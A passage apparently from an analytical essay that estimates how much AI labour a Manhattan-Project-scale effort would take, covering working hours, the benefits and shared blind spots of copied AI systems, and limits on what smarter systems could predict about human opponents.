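Other differences make the historical figures too high. An AI system can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person typically works about 40, and Sytsma uses the resulting ratio of 4.2 in his model. This is the only difference whose size we know with any precision. It is easy to count twice, because converting 5,000 person-years into 60 billion tokens already assumes that people work 2,000 hours a year.

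Copying an AI system also saves the time that people spend teaching one another or, like the Livermore physicists at first, duplicating each other's work. The copy starts with everything the original has learned and can itself be copied immediately, whereas training another physicist takes years.

But copies inherit mistakes along with knowledge. The German uranium project lost years to one bad measurement of graphite that nobody else checked. A thousand copies with the same blind spot would make the same error, so their agreement would prove very little. In war the problem would be worse, because an opponent who found the blind spot could exploit it in every copy. Weisiger thinks early military systems are likely to have such weaknesses. Developers could reduce the danger by using several different models, but they would lose some of the shared knowledge. On balance, copying probably reduces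 the work needed, but no one has measured by how much.

AI systems may also come to think better than the best human experts. Epoch AI suggests a way to reason about them without knowing what they would be like. If a billion AI workers as good as top experts could develop a technology within a few years, so could a billion smarter ones. By the same logic, a smarter system would need fewer than the Manhattan Project's 7,000 to 30,000 expert person-years for the same task, provided it had the same plants and measurements.

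The reduction could be very large for invention, because the laws of nature do not change in response to what the inventor does. It should be smaller against a human opponent. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two roads, a system cannot predict the choice, however well it reasons.
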